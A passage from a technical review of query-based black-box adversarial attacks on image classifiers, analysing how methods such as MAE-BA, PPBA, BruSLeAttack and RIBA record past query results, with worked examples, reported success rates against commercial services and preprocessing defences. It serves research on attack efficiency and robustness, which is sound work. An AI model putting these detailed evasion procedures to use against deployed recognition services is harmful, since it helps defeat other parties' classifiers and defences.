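A more recent attack keeps such a list. *DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for protecting private photographs from unauthorised analysis. The owner of a photograph adds a perturbation that makes classifiers mislabel it, and hides in the file the data needed to remove the perturbation later. The owner first uses surrogate models to make a perturbation that is likely to fool other classifiers, then improves it with queries to the target. This second stage is called the Memory-Assisted Expansion Attack, or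 MAE-BA.

MAE-BA extends SimBA from single pixels to blocks of neighbouring pixels, which the paper calls superpixel blocks. It limits the perturbation to ε = 8/255 and changes a block's pixel values by ξ = ε/2 at each step. It runs for up to 1,000 iterations, each of which goes as follows.

1. Pick a random block and a random direction q in which to change it.
2. Query the current image and note the probability of the correct label, P_before.
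3. On every fifth iteration (s = 5), drop the random block and take the one with the largest entry in the record. Widen it by the expansion size, Ep = 4, and set its entry to zero.
4. Shift the block by ξ in direction q, query again and note P_after.
5. If the probability rose, undo the change and query once more.
6. Write the ratio P_before / P_after into the record beside the block's number.
7. Clip the perturbation so that no value exceeds ε.

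In 1,000 iterations the attacker tests about 800 random blocks and makes about 200 returns to recorded ones.

The ratio has a simple meaning in terms of the loss. If the loss is the cross-entropy, −ln P, where P is the probability of the correct label, then

ln(P_before / P_after) = L_after − L_before

so ranking blocks by the ratio is the same as ranking them by how much they raised the loss. The ratio treats falls at different stages differently from a plain subtraction. A fall from 0.90 to 0.81 gives a ratio of 1.11, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 gives 1.25, although the second fall is much smaller in absolute terms. SimBA's own measure, the drop in probability, would rank the two blocks the other way round.

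### A short run

The numbers in this run are made up. The image starts with a probability of 0.90 for the correct label, and the record is empty.

| Iteration | Block | Probability before | Probability with the change | Outcome | Ratio recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.900 | 0.810 | kept | 1.111 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.810 | 0.840 | undone | 1.000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.800 | kept | 1.013 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.800 | 0.795 | kept | 1.006 |
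| 5 | 6, widened | 0.795 | 0.700 | kept | 1.136 |

At the fifth iteration, block 6 has the largest entry, so the attacker changes it again, along with the pixels around it. If the blocks were eight pixels wide and Ep added four pixels on each side, the widened block would measure 16 × 16. The 64 original pixels would receive a second step, reaching the limit of 8/255, and the 192 new pixels would receive their first.

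The attacker tests the whole widened area with a single query. Testing eight neighbouring blocks separately, as in the calculation at the end of the previous section, would take eight queries but show which of them help. The widened test shows only their combined effect, so the attacker keeps or rejects them together.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) works in the opposite direction, using results on large blocks as the starting point for a search over smaller ones.

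As the pseudocode is written, the run takes 11 queries, with two for each iteration and one to measure the image again after undoing the change to block 11. An attacker who stored the last accepted probability would need only six, one for the original image and one for each change. Over 1,000 iterations, the pseudocode takes between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, and storing the probability reduces this to about 1,000.

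### What the pseudocode leaves out

The record holds a ratio and a block number, but not the direction q that produced the ratio. When the attacker returns to block 6, the pseudocode has already drawn a new random direction. If q is simply a choice between adding and subtracting, half of the returns will go the wrong way. In the run above, the wrong direction would reverse the original change to block 6 and push the surrounding pixels the wrong way too. The probability would rise, the attacker would undo the new change, and the record would then hold 1.000 for block 6, so the most sensitive block found so far would rank level with block 11, which failed. Storing the direction would avoid this without using any more queries.

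The record loses information about failed changes in a similar way. When the attacker shifted block 11 and the probability rose from 0.81 to 0.84, the ratio was 0.96. If the response is close to linear, the opposite shift would have lowered the probability to about 0.78, which would make block 11 the second most useful block in the run. But the pseudocode calculates the ratio only after undoing the change, so it records about 1, and the attacker can't tell later whether the block has no effect or was shifted the wrong way. SimBA avoids the problem by trying the opposite step straight away.

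Three other details affect anyone who wants to reproduce the attack:

- The pseudocode continues only while the classifier's label differs from the correct one. The test should be the other way round, since the attacker wants to continue while the label is still right.
- The clipping comes after the queries. If a block is already at the limit and the attacker pushes it further, the query measures an image outside the allowed budget. The record then holds an effect that disappears when the clipping takes the change back.
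- Setting the entry to zero does not retire a block for long. Step 6 writes a new ratio for the same block in the same iteration, so a block that responds well to widening can come back on the next return. The pseudocode doesn't state whether the block widens again from its new size or from its original one, or whether Ep counts pixels or blocks.

Each step is half of the limit ε, so a pixel can't move any further after two steps in the same direction. A third return to the same block can therefore only help through the pixels that widening adds.

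### How expansion size and frequency affect success

Du and colleagues tested the two settings that control the memory. For these tests they started from clean images without the surrogate stage, so they measured MAE-BA alone.

With an expansion size of zero, the attacker returns to the best block without widening it, as in the query stage of DP-RAE, the group's 2024 version of the method. Success rose significantly as the expansion size grew, then fell when the expansion became too large. Du and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant pixels that blur the direction of the update. This pattern would be expected when summing over a widened block, because gradient entries near a sensitive block tend to agree in sign and add up, while those farther away agree less and cancel.

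Success also rose when the attacker returned to recorded blocks more often. Du and colleagues chose one return in every five iterations to limit the computing overhead, but the pseudocode doesn't make clear where that overhead comes from. A return takes the same number of queries as a random test, and finding the largest number in a short list takes almost no time. A better reason not to return every time is that the attacker needs random tests to find new blocks to return to.

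These are the cleanest results in the paper on whether a record of past queries helps. All versions had the same number of iterations, so a higher success rate suggests that the attacker used the queries better. But a widened block also changes more pixels per query, which might help even if the attacker chose the block at random. Du and colleagues don't report a version with equally large random blocks, which would test this.

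### Whether the memory saves queries

*DP-TRAE* presents the memory as a way to avoid redundant queries and speed up the attack. It reports success rates within 1,000 iterations but not the mean or median number of queries, so readers can check this claim only indirectly.

The main comparison attacks DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, using 1,000 images that the target models classified correctly. DP-TRAE fooled it on 99.0% of images, and so did DP-RAE, which returns to blocks without widening them. SimBA reached 94.6%, its wave-pattern version 95.9%, and SurFree, a label-only attack, 97.2%.

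Both DP methods had a large head start from their initial perturbation, which Du and colleagues made on a group of three surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3). A separate table shows how well it worked on DenseNet-121 before any queries. The next table combines the two sets of results, assuming that both used the same images and starting perturbations.

| Attack | Success before querying | Success after querying | Images left for the query stage | Share of those it fooled |
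|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | none | 94.6% | 1,000 | 95% |
| DP-RAE | 62.7% | 99.0% | 373 | 97% |
| DP-TRAE | 87.6% | 99.0% | 124 | 92% |

The query stage of DP-TRAE succeeded on about 114 of the 124 remaining images, while DP-RAE's query stage, which has no expansion, succeeded on about 363 of 373. DP-TRAE's remaining images were probably harder, because its stronger first stage had already removed the easier ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether expansion helps or hurts. DP-TRAE's improvement over DP-RAE appears in the surrogate stage, where success on DenseNet-121 rose by 25 percentage points.

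The improved surrogate stage concentrates on sensitive positions, but it identifies them from the surrogates' gradients instead of from queries. In the first of ten steps, it doubles the change at the half of the positions with the largest gradients, and it shrinks that share to 5% by the last step. Adding this to the strongest standard method that Du and colleagues tested raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 83.9% to 86.6%.

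Even a low mean number of queries would not have shown whether the memory helped. If 87.6% of images needed one query to confirm that the surrogate stage had worked, and every other image used all 1,000 iterations at three queries each, the mean would still be only about 370. SimBA averaged 1,665 on a different network, but nearly all of that difference would come from the surrogate stage. A useful figure would be the mean over the images that still needed querying after that stage, with and without the memory.

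The SimBA result is also hard to interpret. Krone and colleagues found that, with a larger ℓ∞ limit and up to 10,000 queries, SimBA fooled Inception-v3 on 84.8% of images. SimBA's 94.6% on DenseNet-121 is higher, although the paper gives a limit of 1,000 iterations for black-box attacks. DenseNet-121 may be easier to fool, or SimBA may have run under looser settings. The paper gives no separate settings for the attacks it compares against.

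Du and colleagues also tested whether images made for DenseNet-121 fooled other networks. On average over ten networks, including DenseNet-121 itself, DP-TRAE's images succeeded 81.5% of the time, DP-RAE's 70.8% and SimBA's 10.2%. The surrogate stage explains the gap, and the query stage seems to have worked slightly against it. On each of the six networks that were neither surrogates nor the target, success was lower after querying than before:

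| Network | Before querying DenseNet-121 | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 83.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| VGG-19 | 96.2% | 92.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 44.4% | 43.2% |

The falls are small, between one and four percentage points, but consistent. An attacker who keeps changes because they work on DenseNet-121 fits the perturbation to that network, and some of those changes undo parts of the perturbation that worked on other networks.

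### The Baidu test and the defences

Du and colleagues tested the method on a commercial service, Baidu's cloud image recognition. They aimed to make all three of the service's top categories wrong, a goal Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan called 3-misclassification. The attack succeeded on 46 of 50 images (92%). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

The service misclassified a large share of the images before the queries were finished, which Du and colleagues attribute to the perturbation from the surrogate stage. The test shows that the complete method can fool a real service under a query limit. To show what the memory contributed, they would have had to test the same images using the surrogate perturbation alone, or that perturbation plus a query stage without memory.

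Their test of preprocessing defences has the same problem. A service can alter each image before classifying it to try to destroy the perturbation. Du and colleagues applied five such methods and measured how often the adversarial images still worked.

| Defence | SimBA | SurFree | DP-RAE | DP-TRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial squeezing | 4.5% | 20.0% | 63.1% | 89.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.8% | 23.4% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
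| Gaussian blur | 20.3% | 23.7% | 39.6% | 50.7% |
| JPEG compression | 20.3% | 54.0% | 52.3% | 82.3% |
| Super-resolution | 2.7% | 13.6% | 74.0% | 88.3% |

DP-TRAE did best against every defence, though it beat DP-RAE by only 2.5 points under random resizing. Du and colleagues again attribute the result to the surrogate stage, which looks for weaknesses that different models share. Another reason is probably that SimBA stops as soon as the label changes, so its images end up just past the boundary between two classes, and a slight blur can move them back. The surrogate stage keeps raising the loss for ten steps and can push an image well past the boundary.

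The defence test appears to use finished images made without the defence in place. If an attacker queried a defended service, the defence would also alter the answers that go into the record. Random resizing, for example, would make the probability vary between two queries of the same image, so some of the ratios would reflect the resizing rather than the block.

### Later attacks that keep a map of regions

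Recent attacks that record regions do so for several purposes, but usually not to widen the search around the best ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), the attacker divides the image into square patches and measures how the probability of the correct label changes when a distortion is added to or removed from each patch. The attacker ranks the patches by each measurement and gives both lists to a reinforcement learning agent, a program trained by trial and error, which decides where to add or remove distortions. This attack records more than MAE-BA does, because the removal list shows which earlier changes are no longer needed. According to the paper, the measurements add little overhead because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Against a remote service, the attacker would still have to submit every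 altered image.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) replaces the first round of LocSearchAdv, which uses 5,000 queries to find a starting point, with a priority map of the pixels made from a surrogate. The attacker works through the pixels one by one, using the target's outputs to choose the best change for each. An attacker with a good surrogate avoids those 5,000 queries, but the map can't be made without a surrogate.

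The method most similar to region growing may be a patch attack by Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*. A patch attack changes a small part of the image without restricting how visible the change is. Yang and colleagues merge localised regions into connected patches of irregular shape so that the patches are physically practical, whereas MAE-BA widens a block because the attacker expects the surrounding pixels to be sensitive.

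*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler attack than IMPACT and compares the two. The attacker covers parts of the image with thin coloured rectangles, or strokes. At each step, the attacker tries 25 random strokes and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. For untargeted attacks at the 1% setting, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so about 21 strokes cover 1% of a 224 × 224 image and the first phase takes roughly 525 queries. The attacker then removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 random replacements, and accepts those that improve the result. The attacker keeps a record of the current strokes but does not use it to decide where to search next.

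Unlike Du and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues report the average number of queries with each success rate, and count a failed attack as having used the full limit. The table gives their untargeted results at the 1% setting with a limit of 5,000 queries. The area covered can differ from 1% on individual images, because the attack switches from adding strokes to replacing them based on average coverage over a batch.

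| Target | STROKE: success | STROKE: average queries | IMPACT: success | IMPACT: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 1,045 | 87.2% | 1,236 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 231 | 92.8% | 862 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 880 | 85.6% | 1,315 |

IMPACT did better in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 38.4% against 27.2% at the 2% setting, so choosing positions at random isn't always enough. But in the untargeted case, an attacker who drew every position uniformly at random fooled ResNet-50 on 90% of images within 5,000 queries. LocSearchAdv uses about 5,000 queries in its first round, before it changes any pixels. It ends up changing fewer pixels, about 0.5% of an ImageNet image, but the comparison suggests that testing individual pixels is an inefficient way to find the regions that matter.

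## Turning past results into sampling probabilities

LocSearchAdv and MAE-BA rank the regions they have tested and return to the best ones. A ranking is easy to get wrong after one query per region, and it also goes out of date as the image changes. A softer method gives every region r a weight w_r and draws the next region at random with probability

p_r = w_r / Σ w_s

where the sum covers all regions. A good result raises a region's weight, but a poor result never removes the region altogether. If 100 regions start with a weight of 1 and the attacker raises one of them to 10, that region's chance per draw goes from 1% to about 9%. The other 99 still get 91% of the draws.

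The weights have to balance returning to known regions against exploring new ones. Returning too often pushes the known regions to the limit ε, after which they yield no further gain, and leaves better regions undiscovered. Too much exploration wastes queries on regions that don't matter. MAE-BA fixes the balance in advance by returning on every fifth iteration, whereas weights can adjust it based on query results.

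### Importance sampling in ZOO

ZOO, the early finite-difference attack, measures and updates 128 values at a time. To avoid searching all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image, Chen and colleagues let the attacker perturb a coarse grid of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarge it to the size of the image. For difficult images, the attacker later moves to finer grids. Uniform sampling would spread the queries thinly there, so the attacker draws values as follows.

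1. Take the absolute size of the change made so far at each grid value.
2. Split the grid into blocks and find the largest change in each one. On the 32 × 32 grid the blocks measure 4 × 4, which gives 8 × 8 blocks per colour.
3. Enlarge this block map to the size of the new grid and divide by the total, so that the entries sum to 1.

The attacker needs no separate record of past results, because the perturbation serves as one. When the attacker changes some of the perturbation's values in response to a query result, the blocks containing those values become more likely to be sampled again.

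The size of a change is an indirect measure of sensitivity. Chen and colleagues update the values with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of that value's past gradients. A value therefore moves far mainly when its gradient keeps the same sign, even if the gradient is small. The rule can also reinforce itself, since a block that is sampled more often has more chances to change.

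Taken literally, the rule would give a block the attack has not yet changed a probability of zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by sampling uniformly on the coarsest grid. In their main test, the attacker ran 2,000 iterations on that grid, enough to update each of its 3,072 values about 83 times.

That test, the only one of importance sampling, used a single image, a picture of a bagel that Inception-v3 labelled with 97.0% confidence. The attacker wanted the label "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227 with importance sampling and at iteration 17,403 without it. At two queries per value, that is 3.9 million queries instead of 4.5 million, or about 13% fewer. With only one run on one image, the difference could be luck. The coarse-to-fine grids mattered more, since the attack did not succeed within 20,000 iterations without them.

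The same run shows how a record of past results can become outdated. Adam stores running averages of past gradients, and on the finest grid, with 49,152 values, uniform draws would reach each value only once in 384 iterations. Once the attack had succeeded, the attacker wanted to shrink the perturbation, but Chen and colleagues found that the old averages kept pushing the image towards the target class. Clearing them at that point reduced the perturbation's final ℓ2 length from 3.48 to 3.43.

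### Counting which moves worked

In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) store the direction of each change as well as its result. Their attack, PPBA, builds the perturbation from smooth wave patterns spread over the whole image, so it records results for waves instead of regions. Against a ResNet-50 it uses 1,500 waves, while the image has 150,528 values. In each query, the attacker changes the strength of every wave by −ρ, 0 or +ρ, with ρ = 0.01.

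The attacker wants to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. For each wave and each of the three moves v, the attacker keeps two counts: e_v, the number of times the margin fell after that move, and i_v, the number of times it didn't. All counts start at 1. The success rate of a move is

s_v = e_v / (e_v + i_v)

and the attacker draws the move for the next query with probability

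P(v) = s_v / (s_−ρ + s_0 + s_+ρ)

If the margin falls, the attacker keeps the whole set of changes; otherwise they discard it. They update the counts either way, so failed queries also guide the search.

The table follows one wave through four invented answers.

| Query | Move drawn | Margin | Success rates (−ρ, 0, +ρ) | Chances for the next draw (−ρ, 0, +ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
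| 1 | +ρ | fell | 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| 2 | −ρ | rose | 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 22%, 33%, 44% |
| 3 | +ρ | fell | 1/3, 1/2, 3/4 | 21%, 32%, 47% |
| 4 | +ρ | rose | 1/3, 1/2, 3/5 | 23%, 35%, 42% |

The starting counts of 1 keep every move possible. The chances also stay fairly even, because they are proportional to the success rates. If a wave's moves have succeeded 15%, 20% and 25% of the time, their chances of being sampled are 25%, 33% and 42%.

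Each answer updates the counts of all 1,500 waves, including those that moved the wrong way. Suppose that the classifier responds linearly and that every wave matters equally. With uniform draws, the margin falls half the time. If one particular wave moves the right way, the chance rises to only 51.3%, a difference too small to detect reliably from that wave's counts in 2,000 queries. But slight preferences across all 1,500 waves add up, and in this idealised case they would raise the chance that a query lowers the margin to roughly 70%.

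Steps lower the margin less often on real classifiers than in the idealised case. On 50 images, Li and colleagues found that somewhat more than 20% of PPBA's steps lowered the margin throughout the attack, compared with less than 20% for the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The curvature of the margin and the limit on the perturbation probably account for much of the difference from the idealised figure.

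The counts also include every past result. After 300 tries of a move, one more result changes its success rate by at most a third of a percentage point, even if the gradient has changed direction since the early queries.

Li and colleagues reran the attack with uniform sampling and everything else unchanged, which isolates the effect of the counts. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 limit of 5 and at most 2,000 queries. The means below include failed attacks.

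| Target | Uniform draws: success | Uniform draws: mean queries | With counts: success | With counts: mean queries | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 790 | 84.8% | 668 | 15% |
| VGG-16 | 88.5% | 663 | 90.3% | 548 | 17% |
| Inception-v3 | 62.1% | 1,118 | 65.3% | 1,051 | 6% |

The counts help on all three networks, but restricting the search to smooth waves helps at least as much. On ResNet-50, this restriction reduced the NES attack's mean number of queries from 1,521 to 1,125. SimBA's wave-pattern version, which keeps no counts, needed 779 queries on that network and succeeded on 87.0% of images, a higher rate than PPBA's.

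PPBA also removed the top three labels from 84% of 50 images on Google's Vision service, with a mean of 314 queries per success. That test did not include a version with uniform sampling, so the contribution of the counts is unknown. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes PPBA as returning the second-to-last perturbation, so a reimplementation based on it would differ from Li and colleagues' pseudocode, which returns the last perturbation, the one that changed the label.

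### Weighting single pixels in BruSLeAttack

Knowing which pixels matter helps more when the attacker can change only a few pixels. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) also fixes the colours in advance, so the attacker searches only over pixel positions. Before the attack, the attacker makes one random image in which every colour value is 0 or 1, and each changed pixel takes its colour from that image. The attacker starts with the best of several random sets of B pixels, then repeats the following steps.

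1. Keep b of the B changed pixels, drawn according to their weights, and restore the others to their original colours.
2. Fill the free places with other pixels. The chance of each one is proportional to its weight times the difference between its original colour and its random one.
3. Query the new image. If the attacker's loss falls, accept the new set, and otherwise go back to the old one.

This loss falls as the image gets closer to the wrong label. The attacker stores two numbers for each pixel i: n_i, the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the old or the new set, and a_i, the number of rounds in which removing it failed to lower the loss. The weight is

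αᵢ = α₀ + (aᵢ + z) / (nᵢ + z) − 1

where α₀ is the starting weight and z = 0.01 prevents division by zero. Dividing each α by the sum of all of them gives the sampling probabilities. These are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The textbook Bayesian update would add 1 to a weight for each observation. Vo and colleagues add a ratio of their own design instead, so the method is Bayesian in form more than in detail.

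With α₀ = 1, a pixel that was in use for ten rounds, four of which showed that removing it hurt the attack, has a weight of 0.40. If removing it never hurt, the weight is 0.001. A pixel that the attacker has never tried has a weight of 1. The attacker therefore keeps pixels that proved hard to remove and fills the free places mostly with untried ones. A pixel's weight also falls while it stays in the set untested, so the attacker becomes more likely to test it by removing it.

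The paper's text and equation define a_i differently. The text's definition, which this report uses, counts a pixel when the attacker removes it and the loss fails to fall. The equation reverses the two conditions, so it would give a pixel credit for being added in an unsuccessful round. Only the text's definition fits Vo and colleagues' aim of keeping influential pixels.

The attacker also replaces a smaller share of pixels each round, on a preset schedule, so early rounds cover much of the image and later ones refine a set that already works. But finding one influential pixel doesn't raise the probability of sampling adjacent ones, so the attack doesn't benefit from local coherence.

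Vo and colleagues compared BruSLeAttack with *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), an attack based on random search. They also ran Sparse-RS with BruSLeAttack's fixed random colours to see whether the colours alone explained the gain. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images.

| Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS with fixed colours | BruSLeAttack |
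|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 49.9% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.4% | 10,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| 1.0% | 4,000 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| 1.0% | 10,000 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

The fixed colours made almost no difference by themselves. The 21-point gap at 1.0% and 4,000 queries is far larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation below half a point on CIFAR-10. The gap shrinks to about four points at 10,000 queries, so BruSLeAttack mostly succeeds on the same images with fewer queries.

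BruSLeAttack also differs from the adapted Sparse-RS in its colour-difference weighting and its schedule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the record. On CIFAR-10 the colour-difference weighting added only about one point. Testing a version of BruSLeAttack with equal weights for all pixels would isolate the record's effect, as the uniform version did for PPBA.

The advantage is smaller in untargeted attacks. With a limit of 0.2% of pixels and 1,000 queries, BruSLeAttack fooled the ResNet-50 on 92.2% of images, compared with 88.6% for Sparse-RS. On a vision transformer, the rates were 73.0% and 71.2%. These attacks often end early, perhaps before the attacker has learned much about individual pixels. *Random Logit Scaling* still described BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks in 2026.

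### A controller trained in advance

An attacker can also learn, before the attack starts, how to use a record of past query results. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, apply this to Square Attack, which normally shrinks its random squares on a hand-set schedule. They replace the schedule with a small neural network, the controller, that chooses the size of the next square. A second controller chooses its colour.

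The size controller receives the number of queries so far and a running score of recent success:

Rₜ = γ·Rₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)·rₜ / 0.25

Here rₜ is 1 if the latest square raised the classifier's loss and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly old results lose influence. The score starts at 1 and stays near 1 if a quarter of the squares succeed. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, the score falls to 0.9 if the first square fails and rises to 1.3 if it succeeds. The controller can respond to a run of failures with changes such as smaller squares.

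This very short record shows how well the search is going but not where it has worked, and the attacker still draws each square's position uniformly. Unlike PPBA's counts, though, the record discards old results, so it can reflect changes during the attack.

Yatsura and colleagues trained the controllers on a CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access, then used them unchanged to attack other models. Training through thousands of random steps would give very noisy gradients, so they trained each choice to raise the loss as much as possible at the next step. They acknowledge that this makes the controllers greedy. Training doesn't reward a square that fails to raise the loss immediately but reveals something useful for later steps.

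They measured attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and report improvements of up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 models and up to 20% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet over schedules set by hand. These best-case gains combine the effects of a better schedule and the response to recent success.

### Reinforcement learning on a single image

RIBA, the attack that Krone and colleagues designed, keeps the fullest record of any method in this section. It stores every perturbation the attacker has tried, together with its reward:

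reward = log(highest wrong probability) − log(probability of the correct label)

The attacker uses the stored query results to train two small models, a critic and an actor, from scratch for each image. The critic predicts the reward of a perturbation using a network with one hidden layer of six units. The actor holds a mean and a spread for each value in a 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation, and the attacker samples new perturbations from it. For larger images, the attacker scales up the sampled perturbation.

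After each query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times on stored results and then the actor 120 times on the critic's predictions, without making further queries. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, repeated with three random seeds, raising the number of actor updates from 20 to 120 reduced the mean number of queries from 120 to 107. Raising it to 160 gave no further improvement, which Krone and colleagues attribute to training on increasingly outdated information.

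The training objective also rewards the actor for keeping its spread wide, so it keeps exploring. The weight of this reward adjusts automatically to keep the actor's entropy, a measure of spread, near a target. The usual target in reinforcement learning is minus the number of values, or −3,072 here. Krone and colleagues found that a target of −3, which keeps the draws much more varied, reduced the mean number of queries from 306 to 107. This is the clearest evidence among these attacks that returning to known good perturbations too soon increases the number of queries needed.

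In another of their tests, the attacker submitted several perturbations together and updated only after the whole batch. With eight at a time, the attack needed 24 batches, or about 190 queries, compared with 107 when the attacker updated after every query. Batches of 64 took about 830 queries. Batching lets the attacker contact the service less often, but it chooses each query using an older record of results.

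The table compares RIBA with Square Attack, using successful attacks only. Both succeeded on at least 99% of images.

| Target | RIBA: mean | RIBA: median | Square Attack: mean | Square Attack: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 50 | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 239 | 66 | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 311 | 79 | 204 | 102 |

RIBA clearly outperforms Square Attack on the small images. On ImageNet, its mean query count is higher against both networks, though its median is lower against the transformer. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's quick successes on Inception-v3 to its starting pattern, which suits convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of Inception-v3 images, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack, as would be expected if a record of past queries helps mainly in long attacks.

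### What the attacker knows before the first query

Each of these attacks combines what the attacker learns from the target during the attack with choices made earlier. Learning done earlier uses no queries to the target, but it may not fit the target well.

| Attack | Learned from the target during the attack | Set or learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | size of the changes in each block | grid sizes and when to switch between them |
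| PPBA | six counts for each wave | number of waves, chosen on 100 other images |
| BruSLeAttack | two counts for each pixel | random colours and the replacement schedule |
| Yatsura and colleagues | a running score of recent success | controllers, trained on a CIFAR-10 model |
| RIBA | actor and critic, trained on all earlier answers | settings, tuned on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 |
| GreedyPixel | the best colour change at each pixel | pixel order, from a surrogate |

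Unlike the other methods, *GreedyPixel* chooses which pixel to change next without using the target's answers. It works down a list of pixels ranked by the surrogate's gradient. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for the three colours and keeps the one that lowers the attacker's loss most. The loss can never increase, but a full pass takes 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and over 400,000 on a 224 × 224 one. On large images, an attacker with a realistic query budget reaches only the top of the list, so the quality of the ranking matters a great deal.

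According to the paper, adversarially trained surrogates gave better rankings than ordinary surrogates or a random order, in both efficiency and visual quality. The paper attributes this to their focus on edges and textures, where people also notice changes less.

If the surrogate ranks a useless part of the image highly, the attacker uses eight queries on each pixel there, and the poor results do not lower the ranking of the remaining pixels in that area. Weights like those in BruSLeAttack could correct the mistake. The attacker would set each pixel's initial α₀ from the surrogate's ranking, then raise or lower it based on the target's outputs.

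## Skipping queries that the record makes unnecessary

Sampling weights only make the attacker less likely to query an unpromising region. The attacker can also use the record to skip a query entirely when an earlier answer makes its result predictable. The prediction may be wrong, however, because the image has changed since that earlier answer.

### One sign for each block

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) works under an ℓ∞ limit and changes every number in the image by exactly +ε or −ε. A linear function over a box always has a maximum at a corner, so if the loss is close to linear, the attacker gives up little by ignoring the values in between. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, most of the changes PGD produced at convergence were also +ε or −ε.

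They group the pixels into square blocks, treating each colour separately. The attack starts with −ε everywhere, and the attacker looks for the set S of blocks to switch to +ε. If F(S) is the loss for a given set, the gain from switching one more block b is

Δ(b | S) = F(S ∪ {b}) − F(S)

A plain greedy attacker measures the gain from switching each block, switches the best one, and then measures all the others again because the image has changed. If 32 of 64 blocks end up switched, this takes 1,584 queries.

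### Lazy greedy selection

Moon and colleagues avoid most of these queries with lazy greedy selection, a method from 1978 that Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, explains in general terms. For the attack it works like this:

1. Measure the gain of every block once and sort the blocks by gain.
2. Take the block at the top of the list and measure its gain again on the current image.
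3. If the new gain is positive and still beats the next block's old gain, switch the block. If it beats the next block's but isn't positive, stop.
4. Otherwise put the block back in the list with its new gain, and return to step 2.

The method relies on each block's gain shrinking as the attacker switches more blocks, so an old gain is an upper bound on the current one. If a block's gain was 0.12 earlier, it can't be higher now, and the attacker doesn't need to query that block again while another has a current gain of 0.32.

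In an invented example, six blocks have first gains of A 0.50, B 0.40, C 0.30, D 0.12, E 0.05 and F −0.10. The attacker switches A immediately because its gain is up to date. The rest of the run follows.

| Block measured again | Old gain | New gain | Best old gain among the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 (C) | switch B |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 (D) | put C back |
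| D | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 (C) | switch D |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 (E) | switch C |
| E | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.10 (F) | stop |

The attacker makes 11 measurements, six at the start and five afterwards, while plain greedy selection would make 20 to reach the same four blocks. With 64 blocks, the lazy version needs as few as 96 queries instead of 1,584. In the worst case, it saves no queries. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), which applies the idea to choosing sensors, reports speed-ups of roughly 4 to 40 times on two problems.

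### When gains grow instead of shrinking

Mathematicians call a function submodular if its gains never grow. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any block b outside B, it satisfies

Δ(b | A) ≥ Δ(b | B)

*Submodlib* (2022) describes a software library for such problems that restricts lazy greedy selection to functions guaranteed to have this property. A classifier's loss has no such guarantee, and Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample. The loss is ln(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)), both pixels start at 0, and ε is 1. With both pixels at −1, switching the second to +1 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69, a gain of 0.57. If the first pixel has already been switched, the same change raises the loss from 0.69 to 2.13, a gain of 1.43.

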